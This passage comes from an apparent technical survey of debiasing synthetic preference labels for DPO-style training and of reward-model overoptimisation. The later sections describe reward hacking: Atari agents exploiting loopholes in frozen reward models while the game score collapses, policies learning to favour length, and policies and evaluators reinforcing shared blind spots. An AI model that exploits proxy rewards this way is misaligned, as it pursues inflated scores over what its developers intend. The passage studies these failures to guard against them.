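The bars denote averages, and $\lambda$ (unrelated to the entropy weight earlier) runs from 0, which uses human labels alone, to 1, which is full correction. The estimate is unbiased at any fixed $\lambda$, so the choice affects only the noise. The best value is

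$$\lambda^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(Y, f)}{(1 + n/N)\,\text{Var}(f)}$$

For evenly split labels and a very large pool, this simplifies to $1 - 2d$:

| Disagreement rate | Variance with full correction (human labels alone = 1) | Best $\lambda$ | Variance at the best $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| 17% | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| 25% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 31% | 1.24 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
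| 38% | 1.52 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

Corrected synthetic labels multiply the effective number of human labels but can't replace them. When synthetic and human labels disagree 17% of the time, an unlimited supply of synthetic labels makes 1,000 human labels about as useful as 1,770 would be alone. At 38% disagreement, the equivalent is about 1,060.

A threshold of 25% is strict, because people also disagree with one another. In the research-report comparisons by Lv and colleagues, two experts picked different reports 28.6% of the time. A synthetic labeller as good as a second expert would therefore exceed the threshold, and fully correcting its hard labels would add noise. Soft labels help because a labeller that gives 55% on a close call adds less noise than one that rounds that up to 100%.

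The best $\lambda$ must also be estimated from the data. Angelopoulos and colleagues estimate it from the same human labels and show that the result is never worse than using human labels alone, but this guarantee holds only in the limit of many labels. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that with only $n$ human labels and normally distributed data, the method helps only if the correlation between human and synthetic labels exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$. For evenly split labels, the correlation is $1-2d$, so as a rough guide the disagreement rate $d$ must be below 43% with 50 human labels and below 38% with 20.

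Using the same labels twice also makes the estimate slightly biased and can make its error bars too narrow. Mani and colleagues analyse a standard remedy called cross-fitting, which estimates $\lambda$ on one half of the human labels, applies it to the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the results. This removes the bias but lowers the limit on disagreement, from 38% to about 32% with 20 human labels. A developer with thousands of human labels may still have only 20 that bear on a specific task, such as carrying full cups past chairs.

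### Correcting a preference loss

The same subtraction works on a loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues' general form is the loss on human labels plus $\lambda$ times the difference between the synthetic-label loss on the pool and the synthetic-label loss on the human-labelled pairs. Two methods from February 2026 apply this form to DPO with $\lambda$ fixed at 1.

The first is Debiased Direct Preference Optimization, or DDPO, which Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, designed for language models. Write $\ell(z)$ for the DPO loss when $z$ is the label, with $z$ for a human label and $\hat z$ for a synthetic one. The DDPO loss is

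$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DDPO}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{pool}} \ell(\hat z_j) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human}} w_i\left[\ell(\hat z_i) - \ell(z_i)\right]$$

The weight $w_i$ adjusts for any difference between the model that generated the pool and the model that generated the human-labelled pairs. It is the probability of the two answers under the first model divided by their probability under the second, so it is 1 if the models are the same.

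When the two labels agree, the bracket is zero and the human label has no effect. When they disagree, the bracket equals $\beta m$, because $\log\sigma(x) - \log\sigma(-x) = x$. Here $m$ is the policy's margin for the answer the person preferred. Subtracting the bracket pushes that margin up with constant strength, whereas the push from an ordinary DPO label weakens as the margin grows.

The correction acts through the network's parameters, so it can do more than shift an overall win rate. In the earlier example, synthetic labels favour the fast movement too often in half of all situations and too rarely in the other half. Their average error is zero, so subtracting it would change nothing. In the corrected loss, human labels from each half act mainly on the parameters that matter in that half, pushing the policy away from the fast movement in the first and towards it in the second.

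The second method is DeDPO, from *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, which trains image generators. Its loss is almost the same, without the weights $w_i$, but the paper rewrites it in a revealing way. Training with DeDPO is equivalent to training on every pair with the target

$$t = \hat z + k\,(z - \hat z), \qquad k = \frac{\text{all pairs}}{\text{human-labelled pairs}}$$

for pairs with a human label, and $t = \hat z$ for the rest. Here 1 stands for one image and 0 for the other. With 1,250 human labels among 5,000 pairs, $k$ is 4. If a person chose 1 and the synthetic labeller chose 0, the target is 4. If it was the other way round, the target is −3.

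No probability can equal 4 or −3, so the loss on such a pair alone has no minimum. Across many similar pairs, the targets average out. Suppose the labeller favours A in 62% of pairs and people favour A in 50%. The average target is 0.62 − 4 × 0.12 = 0.14 for the quarter of pairs with human labels and 0.62 for the rest, so the overall average is 0.50, which matches the human rate. As with rDPO's negative weights, the danger is that a flexible model may fit the extreme targets one by one instead of averaging them.

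DeDPO uses a milder version in its experiments. Half of each batch consists of human-labelled pairs, which lowers $k$ to 2 and brings the extreme targets to 2 and −1, but the human-labelled pairs also come up more often. The runs with Stable Diffusion 1.5 lasted 1,000 steps with 128 pairs per step, so each human-labelled pair would have appeared about 51 times and each of the other pairs about 17 times. Training added fresh random noise to the images each time a pair appeared, which should make memorising harder.

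### What the guarantees cover

DeDPO's loss equals, on average, the DPO loss with human labels on every pair. Its main theorem assumes that the developer picks the human-labelled pairs at random and that the synthetic labeller is independent of the training data. Under these conditions, the squared error in the learned margins shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the total number of pairs, even if the labeller's bias never goes away.

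The theorem leaves out a constant that grows with the square of $k$ in the proof, so it doesn't show that a synthetic pair is worth as much as a human one. With 1,250 human labels, enlarging the whole dataset from 5,000 pairs to 100,000 raises $k$ from 4 to 80 and makes the bound 20 times worse. The actual error may not rise this way, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that a fixed set of human labels can be enough to correct an unlimited number of synthetic ones.

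For DDPO, Xia and colleagues bound how far the trained policy's reward falls short of the best possible. The part of the bound that depends on human labels is proportional to $\sqrt{\nu/n}$, where $\nu$ is the disagreement rate, compared with $\sqrt{1/n}$ for human labels alone. They conclude that an accurate labeller makes each human label more useful. Taken literally, the bound implies that $n$ human labels become equivalent to $n/\nu$, so even a labeller that guesses at random would double the effective number of human labels. For an evenly split preference rate, the correct number is $n/(4\nu)$, which exceeds $n$ only when disagreement is below 25%.

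Xia and colleagues also propose DIPO (Debiased Identity Preference Optimization), which doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model. It builds on the same statistical idea as Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*. Both methods let the policy write new answers, use a preference model to estimate how often these would beat the reference policy's answers, and then correct that estimate with human labels on older pairs. In the method of Xu and colleagues, each human-labelled pair contributes the correction

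$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\rho_1 - \rho_2)\,(z - g)$$

where $g$ is the preference model's probability that a person prefers the first answer, and $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the two answers' probabilities under the policy divided by those under the reference policy. If the policy has tripled the probability of the first answer and left the second alone, and a person preferred the first when the model gave it only 60%, the correction is ½ × 2 × 0.4 = +0.4. A pair whose two answers have the same ratio contributes nothing, since it gives no information about whether the policy has improved.

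"Doubly robust" means that the estimate converges to the truth if either the preference model or the reference probabilities are right. The remaining bias depends on the product of the two errors, so it is small when both are fairly small. Xu and colleagues tested this on film reviews, where they could compute the true win rate, 0.681. They replaced the preference model with random numbers, replaced the reference policy with the wrong model, or did both. With enough data, the error became small when at least one was right. When both were wrong, the error was much larger and barely fell beyond 800 pairs.

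The ratios can become very large when the policy writes answers that the reference policy almost never would. Xu et al. and Xia et al. both cap the ratios, which keeps training stable but reintroduces some bias when a ratio exceeds the cap.

DIPO's strongest guarantee is that it estimates the win rate more accurately than is possible with human labels alone. The proof assumes that the judge's error shrinks to zero as the data grow. A judge with a lasting preference for long answers violates this assumption, and such judges are the reason a correction is needed.

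Under any method, synthetic labels stop helping once the policy has learned the human preference rate for every pair. A new human label then differs from that rate only by chance, which a labeller that sees only the two answers can't predict. The covariance in the formula for the best $\lambda$, applied to gradients, becomes zero, and so does $\lambda$. Synthetic labels can therefore help while the policy is still far from human preferences, or if it is too limited to represent them, but the benefit should fade as a flexible policy approaches them. Most fine-tuning runs probably stop well before the policy matches human preferences.

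### Tests on language models

Xia and colleagues tested DDPO on film reviews, summaries and dialogue. In the main tests they flipped 40% of the labels at random to imitate a poor AI labeller and restored the correct label on 20% of the pairs to imitate human annotation. In a further dialogue test, a model with 30 billion parameters (Qwen3-30B) played the part of the human annotators and a much smaller one, Qwen3-1.7B, was the synthetic labeller. The two agreed on 62.43% of pairs. These are the win rates, with the less random of the two sampling settings for summaries and dialogue:

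| Task | Source of label errors | Naive mixing | DDPO | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Random flips | 83.92% | 93.30% | 96.14% |
| Summaries | Random flips | 65.00% | 78.82% | 80.37% |
| Dialogue | Random flips | 55.30% | 67.05% | 68.02% |
| Dialogue | Weaker model | 72.26% | 79.08% | 83.70% |

DDPO beat naive mixing in every test, by 7 to 14 points. But only the last row tests bias, the kind of error DDPO is meant to remove. The other rows use random flips, and a developer who knew the flip rate could correct for those with rDPO, without any paired labels. On the biased labels, DDPO closed 60% of the gap between naive mixing and fully correct labels, compared with 92% in the dialogue test with random flips, although the labellers were about equally accurate. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two tests also differ in other ways, including the judge.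 In the last test, the model that stood in for people also judged the results.

A more serious problem is that none of the tables shows a policy trained only on the correct 20% of labels, which might have outperformed the other methods. At 38% disagreement, full correction estimates the preference rate with about one and a half times the variance of using human labels alone, and disagreement in the main tests was 40%. By the sample-size formula for random flips, the 80% of pairs with noisy labels carry about as much information as clean labels on 3.2% of the dataset. Most of the information was therefore in the 20% of labels that had been restored, and naive mixing may have done badly mainly because it diluted those labels with noisy ones.

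The results for DIPO support using less than full correction. Xia and colleagues also tried DIPO+, which adds a second estimate based on human labels alone and gives it equal weight. This is the same as setting $\lambda$ to 0.5, apart from a factor of two. DIPO+ had a higher win rate than DIPO in all seven comparisons. On summaries with random flips, DIPO+ scored 77.55% and DIPO 71.71%. In a test with two language models that agreed on 78.07% of pairs, DIPO+ scored 82.37% and DIPO 79.00%. For evenly split labels at that rate of agreement, the best $\lambda$ would be about 0.56. The factor of two may explain part of the gain, since doubling the objective has the same effect as halving the penalty for leaving the reference policy.

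DIPO did not consistently beat Sampled IPO, a simpler method that trains on the mixed labels without correction. On summaries with randomly flipped labels, Sampled IPO beat DIPO by about 1.5 points at both sampling settings. In the test with two language models, it trailed DIPO by 2.3 points at one setting and led by 6.7 points at the other.

Xu and colleagues compared their method with several of the noise-resistant losses, though they did not mix human and synthetic labels. With GPT-4o as the judge, their method's summaries beat those of rDPO 65.0% of the time, cDPO 63.5% and Dr. DPO 72.5%. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the reference policy and the policy that generated the data, which their method tolerates but DPO does not. In dialogue, the version of their method with a Bradley-Terry preference model did only about as well as DPO.

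### Tests on image generators

The DeDPO experiments include the baseline that DDPO's lack. The main ones use 5,000 pairs of images from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of choices by users of an image-generating app, or from HPD, a more carefully curated dataset. A quarter of the pairs kept their human labels. Qwen2.5-VL, a model that processes images and text, labelled the rest. The measure is PickScore, a reward model trained on human choices between images, and the generator is Stable Diffusion 1.5:

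| Training labels | Pick-a-Pic (83% agreement) | HPD (93% agreement) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 21.61 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 synthetic, naive mixing | 21.71 | 21.69 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 synthetic, DeDPO | 21.91 | 21.71 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 21.61 |

On Pick-a-Pic, naive mixing did worse than leaving the synthetic labels out, and using the corrected labels did as well as using four times the number of human labels. The differences were small, but the whole gain from plain imitation training to DPO on 5,000 human labels was only 0.24 points, and the standard deviation across 15 random seeds was 0.01 to 0.02. The seeds may have varied only the generation of test images, in which case the spread between training runs could be larger.

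On HPD, DeDPO scored 0.02 points higher than naive mixing, which is within the noise. The synthetic labels there agree with people 93% of the time, which leaves little bias to remove. PickScore is also a poor measure of improvement on HPD, because quadrupling the human labels does not raise it.

The researchers had used PickScore both to select the 5,000 pairs and to measure the results. When they drew 5,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic at random instead, the scores were 21.67 for human labels alone, 21.69 for naive mixing, and 21.75 for DeDPO and for the full set of human labels. The correction still helped, but its advantage over naive mixing fell from 0.20 points to 0.06, and naive mixing no longer did harm.

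About 20 people also compared images without knowing which model made them, judging around 800 pairs for each comparison of two models. Leaving out ties, they preferred DeDPO to naive mixing 57.3% of the time for visual quality and 54.1% overall. They preferred it 53.4% of the time for how well the image followed the prompt, which could be chance. They preferred the model trained on 5,000 human labels to DeDPO 54.0% of the time overall, so the tie on PickScore slightly overstates how well DeDPO did. They did not compare DeDPO with the model trained on 1,250 human labels, so the evidence that adding synthetic labels helped comes only from the automatic scores.

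DeDPO's result with random labels fits the variance calculation well. With the synthetic labels replaced by random ones that were right only half the time, it scored 21.65, above naive mixing (21.56) but below human labels alone (21.76). A tuned $\lambda$ should have fallen to about zero and avoided this drop. DeDPO also did nearly as well with CLIP, an older image-and-text model that agreed with people only 50% of the time, as it did with Qwen2.5-VL. The simple formula doesn't predict this, because it depends only on the disagreement rate. CLIP's errors may follow patterns that the generator can learn to correct.

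The team also held the number of human labels at 1,250 and kept adding synthetic pairs. Naive mixing peaked at 8,800 synthetic pairs and then declined. DeDPO improved slightly up to 38,800 and had declined somewhat by 98,800. Bias is only part of the reason. The team added pairs in order of PickScore, so later pairs were of lower quality, and results also got worse when all the pairs had human labels. With fewer than 1,250 human labels, DeDPO's lead over naive mixing was smaller, as expected if a correction based on a few hundred labels is noisy.

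### Labellers that learned from the same human labels

Suppose the synthetic labeller is a reward model that was trained on the 1,000 human labels from the first example and has memorised them. It picks A on 50% of those pairs, matching the human labels, but still picks A on 60% of the other 9,000. Because the measured discrepancy is zero, the correction leaves the estimate at 60%, even though the true rate may be close to 50%. Most labellers memorise less completely, but any memorisation makes the measured error too small.

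In the DeDPO paper's comparison of labellers on Pick-a-Pic, the correction helped least when the image generator labelled the pairs itself, after learning from the same human labels that the correction uses. Naive mixing scored 21.79 and DeDPO 21.84, an improvement of 0.05 points, which is a quarter of the improvement with Qwen2.5-VL. Reusing the human labels may not be the only cause, because the generator's labels agreed with the human ones 95% of the time by the end of training, which left less to correct.

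The simplest remedy is to train the labeller on some of the human labels and measure its errors on the rest, but this leaves fewer labels for each job. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) avoids most of this loss by dividing the human labels into several parts. For each part, it trains a labeller on all the others and measures that labeller's errors on the part left out. In the paper's tests, this gave narrower and more stable error bars than setting aside half of the labels for training. The developer has to train several labellers, which is easy for a small reward model but takes a lot of compute for a large one. None of this is necessary with a pretrained judge, unless its training data included the same public preference dataset.

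### Correcting a critic

A critic seems well suited to this kind of correction. Labelling a human-judged pair takes very little computation, because the critic only has to score two actions. Comparing its labels with the human ones can also expose both kinds of error. If the coffee robot's critic scores the fast movement higher, either because it underestimates the chance of a spill or because the reward doesn't account for spills, its label will differ from the human label. For DFA, each update would use the preference loss on critic-labelled pairs from the buffer, plus the loss on human labels, minus the loss on the critic's labels for the human-judged pairs.

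The theory assumes a labeller that doesn't change. *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning* (Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the online case. Its method corrects the gradient at every training step but keeps the labeller fixed, whereas a critic changes constantly. For a single update this shouldn't matter, provided that the same version of the critic labels both sets of pairs. An old measurement of the critic's error, however, would give the wrong correction. If the critic favoured the fast movement 12 points too often last week and does so by only 5 points now, subtracting 12 would leave an error of 7 points in the other direction. The developer must therefore have the critic relabel the human-judged pairs as it changes.

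Shoham and colleagues also adjust $\lambda$ during training. After each step, their algorithm moves $\lambda$ in the direction that would have made the corrected gradient shorter. Every $\lambda$ gives the same gradient on average, so making the gradient shorter on average makes it less noisy. They designed this rule for a fixed labeller of unknown quality, but it could also keep $\lambda$ near zero while a critic's labels are still close to random and raise $\lambda$ as the critic improves. The rule might respond slowly if the critic improves late in training, because its adjustments shrink over time.

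Whether the critic is independent of the human labels depends on how it is trained. If it is trained only on the designers' reward, the labels can affect it only indirectly, by changing the policy and therefore the experience in the buffer. This effect is probably much weaker than that of training on the labels themselves. If the developer instead fits a reward model to the human labels and trains the critic on that model's reward, the critic has learned from the same labels that are supposed to check it, so the developer would need to hold some back for the check.

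The random-sample condition looks harder to meet. In DFA's synthetic pairs, one of the two actions comes from a different state, so the critic has to extrapolate. If annotators see only movements the robot made from the same position, the critic will probably be more accurate on the human-judged pairs than on the synthetic ones. For example, it might favour the fast movement 4 percentage points too often on the human-judged pairs and 12 points too often on the synthetic pairs. The correction would then leave 8 points of error on the synthetic pairs. The developer could avoid this by having annotators judge a random selection of the pairs DFA makes.

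Even then, the labels would become outdated as the policy moved on to other states and actions. DDPO's weights and the ratios in doubly robust alignment are meant to correct for such shifts, but they work best for single answers, because the ratios multiply over a sequence of movements. If the current policy is 1.5 times as likely as the old one to make each of ten movements, the weight on that trajectory is about 58.

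The available work does not test the correction on a critic that is still learning. Xia and colleagues leave long-horizon reinforcement learning to future research, and *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* makes no claim about online training. *PERRY* (2025), which uses auxiliary data to estimate a policy's value, discusses prediction-powered inference but describes its own problem as different.

The likely benefit depends mostly on how often the critic and people agree. The air-conditioning critic ranked 69% of pairs correctly when judged by exact returns. If a critic agreed with people that often, it would disagree with them on 31% of pairs, enough to make full correction worse than using the human labels alone. With the best $\lambda$, about 0.38, adding any number of the critic's labels would help at most as much as collecting 17% more human labels.

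## Overoptimising against a proxy

Training a policy hard against a proxy can reinforce the proxy's errors, even if the proxy is right on average. Suppose a developer samples 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. That score is usually high partly because the answer is good and partly because the proxy overrates it. Picking the highest score selects for errors in an answer's favour, even if the errors average zero over all 100 answers.

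Let $X$ be an answer's gold reward and $X+Z$ its proxy score, where the error $Z$ is independent of $X$. If both follow bell curves with mean zero, an answer with proxy score $p$ has an expected gold reward of

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=p] = p\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

When the error varies as much as the gold reward, this is $p/2$, so half of any gain in the proxy score is real. With both standard deviations at 1, keeping the best of $n$ answers gives these average gains:

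| Answers sampled | Proxy gain | Gold gain | Gold gain with a perfect proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The proxy score overstates the gain by a factor of two, but the gold reward keeps rising however many answers the developer samples. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) conclude in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that this sort of noise can't explain the falls in gold reward they observed.

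### When the gold reward falls

Rare but very large errors can make the gold reward fall as more answers are sampled. Suppose the proxy scores 999 answers in 1,000 exactly and overrates the other by 20 points, whatever its quality. If the developer samples 100 answers and picks the one with the highest proxy score, its gold reward averages about 2.3. With 1,000 answers, there is a 63% chance that at least one is overrated. An overrated answer wins even if it is poor, so the average drops to about 1.4.

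The usual safeguard is to limit how far the policy moves from the reference policy, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\text{KL} = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

KL is zero when the two policies are identical. In the DPO example at the start, changing the probabilities of two answers from 0.2 each to 0.3 and 0.1 gives a KL of 0.05, if the other probabilities stay the same. Keeping the best of $n$ answers gives a KL of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 3.6 for 100 answers and 5.9 for 1,000.

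A KL limit does not always help. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are far more common than under a bell curve, some policies reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward with no more gold reward than the reference policy. Suppose, for example, that the share of answers overrated by more than $t$ points is $1/t^2$. One answer in a trillion is then overrated by more than a million points. A policy that gives such an answer once in every thousand attempts has an average proxy gain of about 1,000 points or more. Its KL is only about 0.02 and its gold reward barely changes, because the other 999 attempts are unchanged.

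Kwa and colleagues prove that when the errors are light-tailed, weakening the KL penalty lets the best policy reach arbitrarily high gold reward. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, though they warn that future sources of reward may not be. A critic that extrapolates to movements the robot has never made might be one such source.

The gold reward can also fall without any extreme errors, if the proxy becomes less accurate in the direction that training pushes the policy. Suppose the coffee robot's gold reward at speed $v$ is $4v - v^2$, because moving faster saves time but spills more. A critic trained only on slow movements might learn the straight line $4v$. At a speed of 0.2, the critic's estimate of 0.80 is close to the gold reward of 0.76. At a speed of 2, the gold reward peaks at 4 while the critic estimates 8, and at a speed of 4, the gold reward is zero while the critic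 estimates 16.

Gao and colleagues think this is the main reason the gold reward fell in their experiments. They give answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit.

### The first overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues needed far more judgements to measure overoptimisation than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward. In each pair of answers, they always labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and they trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy, either by training it on the proxy's scores with PPO or by generating many answers and keeping the one the proxy scored highest.

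With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the gold reward followed simple curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

(These $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, unrelated to the coefficients in DFA and DPO.) Shifting a bell curve by $\delta$ standard deviations gives a KL of $\delta^2/2$, so the square root of KL behaves more like a distance. With best-of-$n$, the gain peaks at half the distance at which it falls back to zero, and with PPO at about 37% of that distance. The team chose the best-of-$n$ formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and the formula then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

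Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A policy five times larger started from a higher gold reward but peaked at almost the same KL. PPO needed much more KL than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so a safe KL budget does not carry over from one method to another.

DPO also overoptimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO (which has the squared loss with a finite target margin) and SLiC, each at seven penalty strengths, and used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell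 as KL increased. Under weak penalties, most runs with the largest model peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data.

IPO overoptimised less than the other two, and the smallest model overoptimised almost at once. Penalising long summaries changed the curves but did not stop the win rate from declining. Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs predicted the win rate well, so a developer who watches only those two measures would miss its peak.

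DPO overoptimises, probably because its loss covers only the answers in the dataset. As with likelihood displacement, probability can move to unlabelled answers, and the loss has no term to penalise them if they are bad.

In both studies the gold reward was a model. The curves therefore show how far a policy can be optimised against the proxy before its score from a larger model starts to fall, and human ratings might fall sooner. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. The gold and proxy models were also both versions of GPT-3, so they may have shared some errors, which would make the proxy look safer than it is.

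### How the safe budget grows with data

A proxy trained on more comparisons should withstand more optimisation, but the early studies gave no formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model. Each possible answer has a gold reward drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. A developer has $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, and a share $p$ of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. The average gain in gold reward is then at most

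$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The second limit exists because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a particular prompt. The data contains no information about any other answers to that prompt. The best of $N$ draws from a bell curve is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean, so even a policy that always found the best relevant answer in the data could gain no more than this. Aouad and colleagues construct datasets and policies that come within a constant factor of the limit, including when the labels have Bradley-Terry noise.

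They conclude that the budget $K$ should grow in step with $\log(pM)$, because a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimisation. If $p$ is 0.01, the limit on $K$ is about 5.3 for 10,000 comparisons and 9.9 for a million. A hundred times as much data less than doubles the limit and raises the maximum gain by about 37%.

The researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, used it to choose among up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the highest gold reward reached. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$.

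The experiments clearly rule out the faster kinds of growth but only narrowly favour $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$. The $\log M$ fit explained 99.0%, and it was slightly better for the smallest proxy when Bradley-Terry noise reversed 33.6% of the labels. The fits describe the height of the peak, not the KL at which it occurs, so they support the budget rule only indirectly. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and policy training to future work.

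Mixing in synthetic labels makes it hard to decide what value of $M$ to use. Suppose a developer has 1,000 human labels and a million synthetic ones. With $p$ at 0.01, the rule allows a KL of about 3.0 for the human labels alone and 9.9 for all of them. But the theory assumes that every label follows the gold reward, apart from random noise. If the synthetic labels share a bias, the higher KL limit lets the policy exploit it more. If corrected synthetic labels disagree with people 17% of the time, adding them to 1,000 human labels is like having about 1,770 human labels, which would raise the limit only from 3.0 to 3.6.

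None of these experiments measures how gold reward changes with KL for a policy trained on a mixture of human and synthetic labels, or on preferences derived from Q-values. The DeDPO test in which performance under naive mixing peaked at 8,800 synthetic pairs comes close, but it varied the amount of data rather than how far the policy moved.

### What a weaker penalty does to an error

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) derive an exact formula for the gold reward that a policy loses by training on a proxy. As in DPO, the best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference policy. If the proxy overrates an answer by $\varepsilon$, the policy multiplies its probability by an extra $e^{\varepsilon/\beta}$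 before rescaling. For an answer overrated by 2 points, this factor is 7.4 when $\beta$ is 1 and nearly 3,000 when $\beta$ is 0.25.

The paper's claim that the loss of gold reward grows exponentially with the error and with $1/\beta$ describes the extra factor better than the loss itself. Suppose a good answer has a gold reward of 1 and a bad one 0, the reference policy gives each a probability of one half, and the proxy overrates the bad one by 2. With $\beta$ at 1, a policy trained on the gold reward picks the good answer 73% of the time and one trained on the proxy picks it 27% of the time, a loss of 0.46. With $\beta$ at 0.25, the figures are 98% and 2%, a loss of 0.96, and reducing $\beta$ further cannot raise the loss above 1.

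By the formula, errors that are independent of the gold reward cause no loss of gold reward at a fixed $\beta$, but they increase KL without any benefit. In the bell-curve example, a policy trained on the noisy proxy gains as much gold reward as one trained on the gold reward itself, but its KL is twice as large. The damaging errors are those that favour worse answers, such as a critic's preference for a movement that spills coffee.

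Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared training methods by how much each raised the reward it was optimising for a given KL, but did not measure overoptimisation. Best-of-$n$ came close to the theoretical limit, while PPO, DPO and a third training method fell well short of it.

### Frozen proxies and proxies that keep learning

In all the experiments so far, the proxy or the preference data stayed fixed while the policy moved away from the answers it covered. A developer can instead keep collecting labels on the policy's current behaviour. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* compared the two approaches on nine games. In the standard method, the reward model kept learning from new labels while the agent trained. The team then froze the best reward models from successful runs and trained new agents against them from scratch.

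Agents trained with a frozen reward model did not score significantly higher in any game than agents whose reward model kept learning, although a model that has finished learning might be expected to make training easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse. The agents found loopholes that raised the predicted reward dramatically while the game score collapsed. When the reward model kept learning, annotators could mark such behaviour as worse once it became common. The score still dropped temporarily in some cases, especially with noisy labels, but in these experiments persistent exploitation occurred only with frozen models.

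The synthetic labels in that study had a clear advantage over human labels in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, but they came from the game score, so the result is little evidence about labels from a learned critic. The results do show that correct labels are not enough to make a frozen proxy safe, because the reward model can still be wrong about behaviour the labels don't cover.

Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of replacing the reward model $k$ times at equal intervals. If each new model is as good around the current policy as the first was around the starting policy, the gold reward at distance $d$ is $\beta d \log k$ higher than with a single frozen model. At the distance where the frozen model would peak, this multiplies the gain by $1 + \log k$, or about 2.4 for four models. They did not test this prediction, and it must fail for large enough $k$. Replacing the model also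 does not reduce independent noise, which each new model would still have.

New labels help only if they contain information the policy doesn't already have. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* analyses a model that trains on the majority vote of its own answers. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the correct one 40% of the time. Adding votes then makes the label more stable but more often wrong. A majority of three votes is right 35% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 2%. The paper shows that such errors generally can't be identified without outside labels, because a confident majority looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

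### How a policy and its critic can reinforce an error

Real rewards give a critic outside information, but only about the actions the policy tries. Suppose the designers' reward includes a spill penalty, so the fast movement is worth 4 and the slow one 7.3. If the critic overrates the fast movement at 8.1, its labels train the robot to move fast. The robot then spills coffee and receives low rewards, which bring the critic's estimate down.

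Underestimates are harder to correct. Suppose the critic correctly values the fast movement at 4 but undervalues the slow one at 3. Its labels again train the robot to move fast, so the critic gets little data from slow movements that could raise the 3. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in language models, where policies and their evaluators can settle on shared blind spots.

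In DFA, this loop could remove slow movements from training entirely. Once the last of them have dropped out of the small replay buffer, the critic has no new rewards for them and the algorithm can't form a pair that includes one. This follows from how the algorithm works, but Khorasani and colleagues did not measure how often it happens. Any randomness left in the policy would make it less likely.

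Human labels could break the loop. If a person prefers the slow movement, the label makes the policy more likely to choose it. The robot then tries it again, and the critic can learn its true value from the rewards. A few human labels might correct many synthetic ones, as long as they arrive before the policy becomes too certain.

If the reward leaves out spills, trying both movements only confirms the critic's ranking, and the critic's labels keep moving the policy back towards the fast movement.

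### Brakes and what they cost

Limiting KL is the simplest way to curb overoptimisation, but it restricts useful changes along with harmful ones. When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, the gold reward at any given KL stayed the same. The penalty only made the policy stop sooner, as ending training early would have. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

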